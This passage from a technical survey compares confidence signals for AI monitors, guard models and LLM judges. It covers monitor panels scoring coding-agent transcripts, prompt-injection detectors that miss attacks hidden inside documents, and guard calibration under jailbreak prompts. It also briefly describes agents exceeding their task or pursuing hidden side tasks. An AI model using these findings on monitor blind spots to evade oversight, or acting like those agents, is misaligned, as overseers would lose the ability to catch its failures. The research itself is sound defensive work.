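Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) is the largest published comparison of repeated and combined monitor scores. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions, then had 16 models score 2,904 coding transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. Averaging scores from different models consistently beat rerunning one model. Reruns helped some smaller models but helped the largest ones little, because their scores were already stable.

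Two of Apollo's examples illustrate the difference. In one, an agent ran a full production pipeline when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

| Transcript | Reference severity | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pipeline | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Public token | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |

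GPT-5.5 gave both transcripts a 7. If those scores are stable, rerunning it would not separate the transcripts, but averaging the scores of three models does. Apollo chose these cases to show disagreement, so they exaggerate the usual benefit of averaging across models. Across the whole dataset, the best single model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, the best pair 0.91 and the best trio 0.92. The lowest average error fell from 0.90 points for one model to 0.82 for three. These figures are upper limits because Apollo chose the combinations using the same data it measured them on.

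Every winning combination used models from more than one company. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between some Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a panel from one company would keep most of its shared errors. The reference scores also came from a group of language models, so a combination could score well by reproducing any biases those models share with the judges. Apollo Research notes that averages allow finer thresholds than whole-number scores, but it doesn't report how many failures a panel catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

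Combining different kinds of run from one model can also help. Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ's token probabilities from one run with reasoning and one without. At a 1% false-alarm rate on a set of medical questions, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. Reasoning helped here because the model made few false alarms on this set, so a strict threshold had few confident errors to exclude. On the other sets, the average also matched or beat the better of the two modes.

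OpenAI already checks each transcript with several monitors, including older models, according to a reply under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by OpenAI staff. The reply gives no figures for what the extra checks catch. According to the post itself, monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was the main monitor at the time. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those transcripts pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, but employees may notice only the obvious cases.

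Transluce's judge predicts resampling agreement, which takes less compute than measuring it with repeated runs. It marks a verdict as a "tough call" if it predicts that repeated judging would split about evenly. This is a form of verbalized confidence, and Transluce doesn't report whether repeated runs actually split on these transcripts.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare token probability, repeated yes-or-no votes and averaged graded scores on the same agent transcripts at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. A promising candidate is the method in G-Eval, which averages the possible scores, here 1 to 10, weighted by their token probabilities. This gives a nearly continuous score from one run. If the monitor reasons first, the operator could average this score over several runs. Whether the result distinguishes among the highest-scoring transcripts would depend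 on how much the reasoning concentrates probability on a single score.

Such a comparison needs many benign transcripts. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors gave each transcript a probability from 0 to 1 that the agent was pursuing a hidden side task, and METR set the threshold at 5% false alarms. Only about six of the 120 benign runs determined that threshold. When METR recomputed the threshold on resampled data, the 95% intervals for the share of side tasks that the monitors missed were as wide as 50 percentage points, compared with at most about 10 when it kept the threshold fixed. Even a monitor with no false alarms on 120 benign runs could have a true false-alarm rate of 2.5%. A study would need 6,000 benign transcripts for six to lie above a threshold set at 0.1% false alarms, and testing five-run averages would take 30,000 monitor calls on those transcripts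 alone.

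## How each signal fails when the inputs change

Operators calibrate a confidence signal on past inputs, but later inputs can differ. Attackers invent new jailbreaks, users write in new slang, and companies replace the chatbot whose replies a guard model checks. Sometimes errors still score lower than correct verdicts and only the scale of the scores is wrong, so a new temperature or threshold fixes the problem. Rescaling can't help when errors no longer reliably score lower. The worst case is a model that becomes almost certain of every verdict, because its errors and correct verdicts then get nearly the same scores.

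### Telling the failures apart

Prompt injection detectors provide an example of each failure. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text, such as an email or web page, and meant to redirect the model reading it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for attacks hidden inside documents. These attacks were innocently worded instructions, such as to translate the output or write it in a cipher.

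ProtectAI-v2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 are classifiers that output an attack probability. Qwen2.5-7B is a general language model. Biswas asked it whether a text contained an injection and used the token probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC here measures how well the score separates attacks from harmless text.

| Detector and attacks | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Mean score of attacks |
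|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standalone | 0.960 | 31% | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hidden | 0.909 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| ProtectAI-v2, standalone | 0.882 | 55% | 1.0% | 0.41 |
| ProtectAI-v2, hidden | 0.424 | 69% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, standalone | 0.942 | 53% | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 86M, hidden | 0.625 | 69% | 15% | 0.003 |

Qwen still ranked most hidden attacks above harmless documents, but all its scores were lower, so the old threshold was too high. An operator could lower the threshold using only a new sample of harmless documents. Biswas doesn't report how many attacks Qwen would then catch at a 1% false alarm rate.

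ProtectAI-v2 ranked hidden attacks below harmless documents more often than not, so no threshold would make it useful. A further experiment suggests that the coherent text around an attack lowers its score. When Biswas surrounded an innocently worded instruction with 600 characters of ordinary document text, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007. With meaningless padding of the same length, the average was 0.600, so the extra length did not cause the low score.

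Prompt-Guard-2 gave nearly every hidden attack a probability close to 1 of being harmless. Softening its probabilities would lower its confidence on all documents but would hardly help an operator find the attacks.

Biswas also reports that the detectors' average confidence on the attacks they missed was at least 99%. The thresholds largely guarantee this result, because they lay between 0.004 and 0.028 and any missed attack must have scored below its detector's threshold. The low mean scores in the table are better evidence because they cover all attacks.

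An overall ECE can hide these failures. On a set of hidden scams and misinformation, Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 across all texts but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a detector that scored every text 0 would have had an overall ECE of 0.072.

### Guard models and jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 moderation benchmarks. Average ECE ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 for user prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 for chatbot replies. Most models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Calibration also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard, for example, had an ECE of 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another.

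They then tested the models on prompts produced by jailbreak attacks. Six of the nine could classify prompts:

| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.587 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.462 | 0.445 | 0.363 |
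| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.545 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 | 0.343 | 0.262 |

Mean ECE on user prompts rose from 0.211 to 0.508 when the prompts were jailbreaks. On replies to jailbreaks, the mean over all nine models was 0.203, about the same as on ordinary replies. An operator facing jailbreaks can therefore trust a guard's confidence more when it classifies the chatbot's reply than when it classifies the user's prompt.

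Some of the calibration error in these figures comes from underconfidence. WildGuard's F1 score on the jailbreak prompts was 0.928, so at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 0.215 of WildGuard's 0.349 ECE must come from underconfidence. Llama Guard's ECE of 0.693 is possible only if at least 39% of its verdicts were wrong. The two guards therefore need different corrections, even though both have a high ECE.

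Temperature scaling barely helped with the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperatures on XSTest, a small benchmark that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A temperature worked better when it was fitted on data similar to the test data. On replies from WildGuardMix, another benchmark, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.111 to 0.130, while one fitted on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 0.086.

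Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a space, and reads the label probabilities. For each real message, the operator divides each label's probability by its probability for the space, then renormalises. Llama Guard 2 gave a space a 98.9% probability of being safe. A message with an unsafe score of 0.10 would therefore get

$$\frac{0.10/0.011}{0.10/0.011+0.90/0.989}\approx 0.91,$$

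which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

Much of contextual calibration's improvement on jailbreaks probably comes from pushing verdicts toward "unsafe" on a test full of attacks. Given a single space as input, five of the six guards rated it more likely safe than unsafe, so the correction moved their verdicts toward "unsafe", and their ECE on jailbreaks fell. Aegis Defensive gave the space only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so the correction moved its verdicts toward "safe", and its ECE rose. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where most prompts are harmless, contextual calibration raised Llama Guard 2's ECE from 0.137 to 0.394. The jailbreak results are therefore a poor reason to choose this method for traffic that is expected to be mostly harmless.

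The guards' calibration also varied with the chatbot whose replies they checked. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 0.058 on replies from Qwen and 0.394 on replies from Zephyr. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 replies, spread over up to 15 confidence bins, so chance could account for part of the difference.

Newer and larger guards don't reliably avoid calibration problems. In the 2026 tests by Lek and colleagues, which used benchmarks held out from training, the average ECE of ShieldGemma was 0.198 with 2 billion parameters, 0.119 with 9 billion and 0.161 with 27 billion.

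### Judges on unfamiliar tasks

A judge's confidence can rise on tasks that are supposed to be less familiar. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the token probabilities of six general-purpose judges on MT-Bench, which has 80 difficult but common tasks, and on 170 novel instructions from the PandaLM test set. The judges gave their verdict before any explanation.

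When the judges compared two answers, all six were more confident on the novel instructions, and average confidence rose from 0.797 to 0.850. GPT-4o had the largest increase, from 0.699 to 0.809. When the judges graded one answer at a time, average confidence stayed at 0.65 because increases for some judges offset decreases for others. Llama 3 70B's confidence fell by 0.096, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.056.

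Xie and colleagues didn't compare these probabilities with accuracy here, so the higher confidence may have been justified. Some of the novel instructions may have produced pairs that were easier to compare. The results show that an operator can't rely on average confidence to fall when a judge is given a new kind of task. A fixed threshold would also send a different share of verdicts for human review, whether or not the error rate had changed.

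### Token probability and votes on the same new inputs

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two signals under shift in a small study of text extraction, *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to list the people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested it on filings, financial news and tweets. They measured agreement as the share of five samples, drawn at temperature 0.7, that contained a given name with the same type.

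| Signal | AUROC, filings | AUROC, news | AUROC, tweets | ECE, filings | ECE, news | ECE, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Probability of the name | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.362 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
| Agreement | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.100 |

The probability of the whole output was the best of the three signals for ranking errors on filings but the worst on news and tweets. This is probably because the model wrote its answers as structured data. Once it had learned the format, the brackets and field names had probabilities near 1 on any input, which hid the uncertainty about the names it filled in. An operator can avoid this problem by using only the probabilities of the tokens that state the verdict.

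Agreement's ability to rank errors barely declined, but it was weaker to begin with. The probability of the name ranked errors better than agreement did on all three kinds of text. However, in a single training run with a larger model, agreement was the best signal on news, so the order of the signals can change.

Agreement had a low ECE, but on news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement were less often correct than those in the next confidence group down. An operator who accepted only unanimous results would have chosen the less accurate group. Zheng and colleagues didn't recalibrate the model's token probabilities before comparing them with agreement. The token probabilities had a similar ECE on all three kinds of text, so a correction fitted on filings might have removed much of it.

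On filings, accepting only the 40% of sentences with the highest name probabilities cut the share with an error from 34.3% to under 2%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no threshold on any signal gave a usefully large group of error-free sentences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an operator should first check whether the inputs have changed too much, and only then use confidence to choose individual results. The task and the small models are very different from those in most safety judging, so the error rates themselves may not apply there.

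### How much doubt a unanimous vote leaves

An operator who counts votes must decide how likely a unanimous verdict is to be wrong. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, studied this for robots that must execute an instruction, ask a question or refuse. A language model labels each instruction as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe in ten sampled runs. If $n_c$ runs return label $c$, its estimated probability is

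$$p_c=\frac{n_c+\nu}{10+4\nu}.$$

The pseudo-count $\nu$ adds a small number of votes to every label. With $\nu=0.1$, ten votes for "clear" give a probability of 0.97, and with $\nu=0.5$ they give 0.88. Derner fitted $\nu$ on 432 labelled household instructions.

The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Executing costs 5 if the instruction is ambiguous, 3 if it is infeasible and 20 if it is unsafe. Asking costs 1 if it is clear, 0 if it is ambiguous, 1 if it is infeasible and 2 if it is unsafe. After ten votes for "clear", the expected costs are

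$$\text{execute: }\frac{28\nu}{10+4\nu},\qquad \text{ask: }\frac{(10+\nu)+\nu+2\nu}{10+4\nu}=1.$$

Executing therefore has the lower expected loss only if $\nu<5/12\approx 0.417$. A tiny change in $\nu$ across this threshold changes how the robot acts on every unanimous "clear" vote.

This happened with Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, whose ten votes were unanimous on 98% of the calibration items. Its fitted $\nu$ was 0.447, so the robot always asked. On household test instructions, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, so asking was a reasonable precaution, although the estimated saving was within sampling error. In two new settings, a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, but the robot still asked about each one. These needless questions accounted for 0.232 of the total cost of 0.271 per instruction. Asking the model what to do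 instead had a total cost of 0.094.

The shift made the inputs easier, so the vote's confidence was too low. Confidence that is too high is more dangerous. A unanimous vote was right 81% of the time at home and 100% of the time in the factory, so no single confidence value is correct for both, and a value fitted in the factory would be too high for a household robot. When Derner fitted $\nu$ on either new setting and used it for household instructions, the cost rose for four of the six model configurations. Histogram binning would fail in the same way, since it also sets a unanimous vote's confidence from old data.

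CATWAY reduces this dependence by combining the vote with the model's separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. With weights fitted on the household data, it lowered Gemma's cost in the new settings from 0.271 to 0.028. Token probabilities corrected with one temperature from the household data gave an even lower cost there, 0.022. This comparison is weak evidence against votes, because the vote's cost would have fallen to 0.039 if the fitted value had been 0.398 instead of 0.447.

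### Signals that share a source

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured three versions of a reasoning model's stated confidence when the inputs change, although the test appears to compare token probability with self-consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence, then tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic.

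Their "token probability" is calculated from the first digit of the stated confidence, not from the answer. If the digits 9 and 6 are equally probable after "0.", the score is the average of 0.95 and 0.65, or 0.80. Their "self-consistency" takes the most common answer and averages the stated confidence across the runs that produced it. If three of four runs agree, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.9, whereas resampling agreement would be 0.75.

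Before the reward-based training, some models also went through CalibSFT, a fine-tuning stage that teaches them to use a wider range of confidence figures.

| Signal and training | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other | ECE, maths | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, reward only | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Digit probability, reward only | 0.836 | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.305 |
| Average within the winning group, reward only | 0.854 | 0.708 | 0.176 | 0.305 |
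| Stated confidence, with CalibSFT | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| Digit probability, with CalibSFT | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.101 | 0.193 |
| Average within the winning group, with CalibSFT | 0.876 | 0.725 | 0.097 | 0.182 |

Outside maths, all three signals became worse at ranking errors and less well calibrated, by similar amounts. This similarity is unsurprising because the signals share a source, and it doesn't show how vote shares or answer probabilities would have changed. CalibSFT substantially reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions but only slightly improved ranking.

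In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used labelled questions from each group of benchmarks to choose a threshold that kept errors among accepted answers below 20%. With the reward alone, the model could answer 86% of the maths questions but none of the others. With CalibSFT, it could answer 89% of the maths questions and 20% of the others. A signal that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have allowed 92% and 54%. The new labels restored the error limit, but poor ranking outside maths made the model abstain on most of the questions it could have answered there.

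### Ensembles and resampled training data

Research from before large language models gives some reason to expect ensembles to be more robust when the inputs change. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested image, text and advertising classifiers on increasingly altered or unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling worked well on data like the calibration set but got worse as the data became less like it. Averaging the probabilities of separately trained networks was more robust, and about five networks were often enough.

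Averaging helps when the networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs. If five networks put the probability that a message is unsafe at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.10, the average is 0.64, although each network gives its own verdict a probability of at least 0.80.

These networks usually differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Bootstrapping would seem to add useful variety, but Nixon and colleagues found in 2020 that it brought no benefit over simpler ensembles. One drawback is that a bootstrap sample draws $n$ items with replacement from $n$ originals, so each network sees only about

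$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%$$

of the distinct items. Bootstrapping brought no benefit even after the researchers adjusted for this loss.

The reward-model ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied only partly fit this history. They beat single models but still shared errors on responses far from the original data. Bootstrap agreement, which comes from changing the worked examples, has even less variety than these ensembles.

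### Why error guarantees lapse

A guarantee like SCOPE's assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. It can fail even if the judge, the threshold and the error rate on each type of message stay the same. Suppose that 5% of accepted verdicts on ordinary messages are wrong, compared with 60% on messages that use a certain jailbreak. If the jailbreak makes up 5% of accepted verdicts, the overall error rate is

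$$0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.60=7.75\%,$$

which is within a 10% limit. If its share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 21.5%. A larger calibration set from the earlier period would not prevent this.

If only the mix of input types has changed, the operator can give more weight to calibration cases of the type that has become more common and choose a new threshold. This requires recognising the type and having enough labelled examples of it, so it doesn't work for a new kind of jailbreak, which has no labelled examples.

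Unlabelled data can repair only part of the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* fits a confidence score $C$ to predict whether a second run will agree with the first. Its guarantee also assumes that calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. Let $Z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $S$ be the probability that another run agrees. Then

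$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

After the inputs shift, an operator can collect new messages, run the judge twice on each and refit the score, which reduces the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between agreement and accuracy, and the operator can't measure it without labels. If runs agree 95% of the time but are right 60% of the time, even a perfectly refit score would be 0.95, which is 0.35 too high.

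A rule can still work when the inputs change and its guarantee no longer holds, but the operator can't know in advance whether it will. Derner tested a rule based on conformal prediction, the theory behind SCOPE, in the two new robot settings, using thresholds from the household data. The rule's average cost was 0.053, compared with 0.052 for CATWAY.

### Does disagreement between the signals give a warning?

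If a judge answers with one token, its token probability and its vote share at a sampling temperature of 1 differ only by sampling noise, so the difference can't be used to detect a shift in the inputs. If the judge reasons first, a token probability of 0.99 alongside a 3–2 vote is a sign that the verdict depends on which reasoning it happened to write, though one could see this from the votes alone.

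Comparing the signals doesn't reveal a wrong verdict when both are high. Gemma's 38 wrong unanimous votes are the kind of error an operator most needs to find, and a high token probability would only have made those verdicts look more reliable.

Derner tried a related adjustment that needs no labels, rescaling CATWAY's probabilities so that their average matched how often the vote and the model's stated probabilities favoured the same label. The average cost fell from 0.052 to 0.051 in the two new robot settings and from 0.120 to 0.111 on a benchmark by other researchers, but rose from 0.277 to 0.294 on household tests. Disagreement between these signals was therefore little use for correcting confidence. Derner didn't test whether disagreement could trigger an alarm.

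Labelling a random sample of accepted verdicts is a more direct check. In the jailbreak example, a person reviewing 100 accepted verdicts would expect to find about 8 errors before the shift and 21 or 22 after it. The sample needs to include high-confidence verdicts, because a team that reviews only the uncertain ones would never see the errors that both signals miss.

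## What each signal costs and when it is available

Some providers return the token probability with the verdict at no extra cost, while others don't return it. Resampling works with any model, but each run adds to the cost.

### The price of extra runs

Let $I$ be the number of input tokens and $O$ the number of output tokens in one run. If the server caches the input, meaning that it stores its computations on the prompt and reuses them, then $k$ runs process

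$$I+kO$$

tokens. Without a cache, they process $k(I+O)$. In dollars, the difference between short and long outputs is larger, because providers charge more for output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output. The table applies these prices to a transcript of 10,000 tokens. The first run pays the full input price and later runs pay the cached price.

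| Runs | One-token verdict, tokens | Cost | Verdict after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,001 | $0.025 | 11,001 | $0.040 |
| 5 | 10,005 | $0.035 | 15,005 | $0.110 |
| 20 | 10,020 | $0.073 | 30,020 | $0.373 |

With a one-token judge, five runs cost 40% more than one. With a reasoning judge, five runs cost 2.75 times as much as one, and 20 runs cost 9.3 times as much. At 100,000 transcripts a day, running a one-token judge once on each transcript would cost about $2,500 a day, and running a reasoning judge 20 times on each would cost about $37,300 a day.

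A cache covers only the part of a prompt that matches an earlier prompt from the beginning. Swapping two long answers therefore keeps the cache from covering them, and judging a 10,000-token pair in both orders costs up to $0.050, more than five identical one-token runs. Bootstrap agreement has the same problem if the worked examples come before the transcript. Putting them after it would keep most of the saving but could change the verdicts.

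Having a judge reason before it answers may not be worth the extra tokens. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 13 small models as judges of students' answers, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 output tokens. Six of the 13 did better with the short limit. The longer limit raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 86.6% but lowered Phi-4's from 89.6% to 87.2%.

### How many runs a majority needs

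Suppose a judge gives its less common verdict with probability $\eta<\tfrac12$. Count each run as 1 if it returns the usual verdict and 0 if not, so the average over $r$ runs should be $1-\eta$. With an odd number of runs, the majority is the less common verdict only if this average falls below $\tfrac12$, a shortfall of more than $\tfrac12-\eta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of $r$ independent values between 0 and 1 falls short by $t$ or more to $e^{-2rt^2}$. Therefore

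$$P(\text{majority is the less common verdict})\le e^{-2r(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, use this bound to decide how often to rerun tests of self-improving programs. To keep the probability below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$r\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

The table uses $\delta=0.05$ and rounds up to odd numbers. The last column comes from the binomial formula.

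| Probability of the less common verdict | Runs by the bound | Runs actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 39 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 151 | 67 |

The bound is at least twice the number of runs necessary, but it shows why close calls need more runs. Halving the distance between $\eta$ and one half quadruples the number. Getting many verdicts right at once also takes more runs. For 40 results with $\eta=2/11$, Wang and colleagues need 35 runs per result by the bound and 17 by the exact calculation.

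Repeated runs show the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b check each grading criterion for coding agents nine times. Most of the nine runs were wrong on 19.8% of the criteria. On those criteria, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 10.5% with one run to 2.4% with seven. It was zero with nine only because the same nine runs were used to select those criteria.

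Repetition can even make the accepted answers worse overall, as an example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) illustrates. Suppose 40% of answers are right, and a verifier always accepts nine-tenths of those and never accepts the rest. It accepts 40% of the wrong answers with probability 0.05 and the other 60% with probability 0.75, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are right is

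$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.47}\approx 56.1\%.$$

A majority vote over many calls rejects all the wrong answers that the verifier rarely accepts, but passes all those it usually accepts. The vote therefore passes 60% of wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 50%.

### Stopping early

Adaptive stopping ends the runs once further runs are unlikely to change the result. In a vote over five runs, the operator can stop as soon as three agree. This always returns the same verdict as all five runs would, and it takes 3.3 runs on average if the judge gives its usual verdict with probability 0.9. But stopping early loses some of the confidence signal, because a vote that stops at 3–0 might have ended anywhere from 5–0 to 3–2.

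*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi et al., 2025) also uses the confidence of each run. For each of $K$ candidate answers, it multiplies one factor per run. The factor is the run's confidence $C$ if the run returned that answer and $(1-C)/(K-1)$ if it returned another. It then scales the products into scores that add up to 1 and stops sampling when the highest score passes a threshold. With two labels, two "unsafe" runs with confidence 0.9 and 0.8 give odds of $9\times4=36$ for "unsafe", or a score of 0.97. If the second run had returned "safe", the odds would be $9/4$ and the score 0.69, so sampling would continue.

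They tested the method on five sets of reasoning questions using two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Average runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | 16.0 | 73.0% |
| Stopping by vote counts alone | 8.6 | 72.6% |
| CGES, with confidence | 6.7 | 72.5% |

CGES used 58% fewer runs than the fixed vote, but stopping by vote counts already saved 46%. The savings also depended on the questions, with CGES needing 2.4 runs on grade-school maths and 12.4 on GPQA. It also lost 2.1 points of accuracy on GPQA because confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The reported savings are slightly optimistic, since Aghazadeh and colleagues chose each threshold by comparing its accuracy with the fixed vote's.

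The confidence scores in these tests came from tokens throughout the response or from a separate reward model. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict token's probability would be a poor substitute, because it is often so close to 1 that a single run would pass almost any threshold.

Adaptive runs also have to happen one after another. CGES cut the average time per question from 46 to 24 seconds when the server handled one run at a time, but an operator with enough hardware can start all 16 runs of a fixed vote together and finish much sooner. This matters if a moderator must act before a message appears.

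### Comparing checks by price

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare fresh votes with one-pass probabilities in a method called PriceCheck. They define the price of a check as its cost per run, how often it agrees with right answers, and how often it agrees with wrong ones. They measured all three on about 2,300 answers to competition maths problems, of which 4.3% were wrong. In one check, a model works backwards from the proposed answer to write reasoning that leads to it, and another model tries to recover the answer from that reasoning.

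| Check | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Ratio | Tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 8.9 | 5,384 |
| Fresh solution, 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 7.5 | 4,801 |
| Backward check, 8B model | 70.1% | 10.8% | 6.5 | 1,034 |
| Average log probability of the solution | 61.9% | 30.3% | 2.0 | 0 |
| P(True) | 72.5% | 54.5% | 1.3 | 0 |

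By Bayes' rule, each agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio in the fourth column. If an operator accepted an answer only when one fresh 8B solution confirmed it, they would accept 77% of answers, with 0.5% wrong. Using P(True) instead, they would accept 72%, with 3.2% wrong. The 1.7B model's vote was nearly as informative as the 8B model's and took about a fifth of the compute.

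The probabilities need a threshold to become a yes or no, and the table uses the one with the largest gap between the two agreement rates. In Lee and colleagues' tests, neither probability passed a statistical test for an error limit of 2% or less at any threshold on any of 15 data splits. Combinations of the other checks passed at a limit of 1.5% on all 15 splits and accepted 76.1% of answers on average. Some of the combinations that used the least computation ran a small model first and sent only undecided answers to the 8B model.

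Fresh votes are probably worth far less for safety verdicts than for maths problems. Two wrong solutions to a maths problem rarely reach the same number, but two wrong verdicts always match if the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe". In the grading comparison by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, accuracy was about 74% and mean agreement about 0.97, so votes must have agreed with wrong majority verdicts at least 88% of the time. Each agreeing vote would then multiply the odds that the verdict is correct by at most 1.13, compared with 8.9 in the maths tests. Before paying for votes, an operator should therefore use labelled safety data to measure how often votes agree with correct verdicts and how often they agree with wrong ones.

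### What the interfaces return

Hu could not get option probabilities from gpt-5.4-mini for the moderation benchmark. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the larger commercial models return:

| Model | Token probabilities | Most tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
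| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| All Claude models | No | – |

DeepSeek and xAI also return token probabilities, according to *LLM-FACETS* (2026).

For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the availability of token probabilities probably depends on the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that both models can run with reasoning effort set to "none", which is the default. A user-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from other GPT-5 models. One user in the thread also found that gpt-5.1 accepted a request for alternative tokens but returned none unless the request contained a second parameter, so missing probabilities can result from a mistake in the request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page that uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its example, still has a field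 for token probabilities but refers readers to a separate guide for the parameters that reasoning models don't support. The safest way to check availability is to send a test request with the exact model and settings.

Limiting the list of token probabilities to 20 tokens does little harm to ranking. When Gulati and Wunder imposed this limit on their three open judges, AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, and both "yes" and "no" were missing from the list in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) worked within the same limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

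Models that always reason can't give a one-token verdict. Three such models in the tests by Laddha and colleagues used up the ten-token limit before reaching a verdict. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) works around this by interrupting the reasoning, asking for the current answer as a single token and recording the option probabilities. These probabilities are less extreme than those at the end of the reasoning, but the model often hasn't settled on an answer yet, so they may not describe its final verdict.

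Resampling needs no probabilities, but operators can't always control the sampling temperature. Ding, for example, could not set it for the Claude models.

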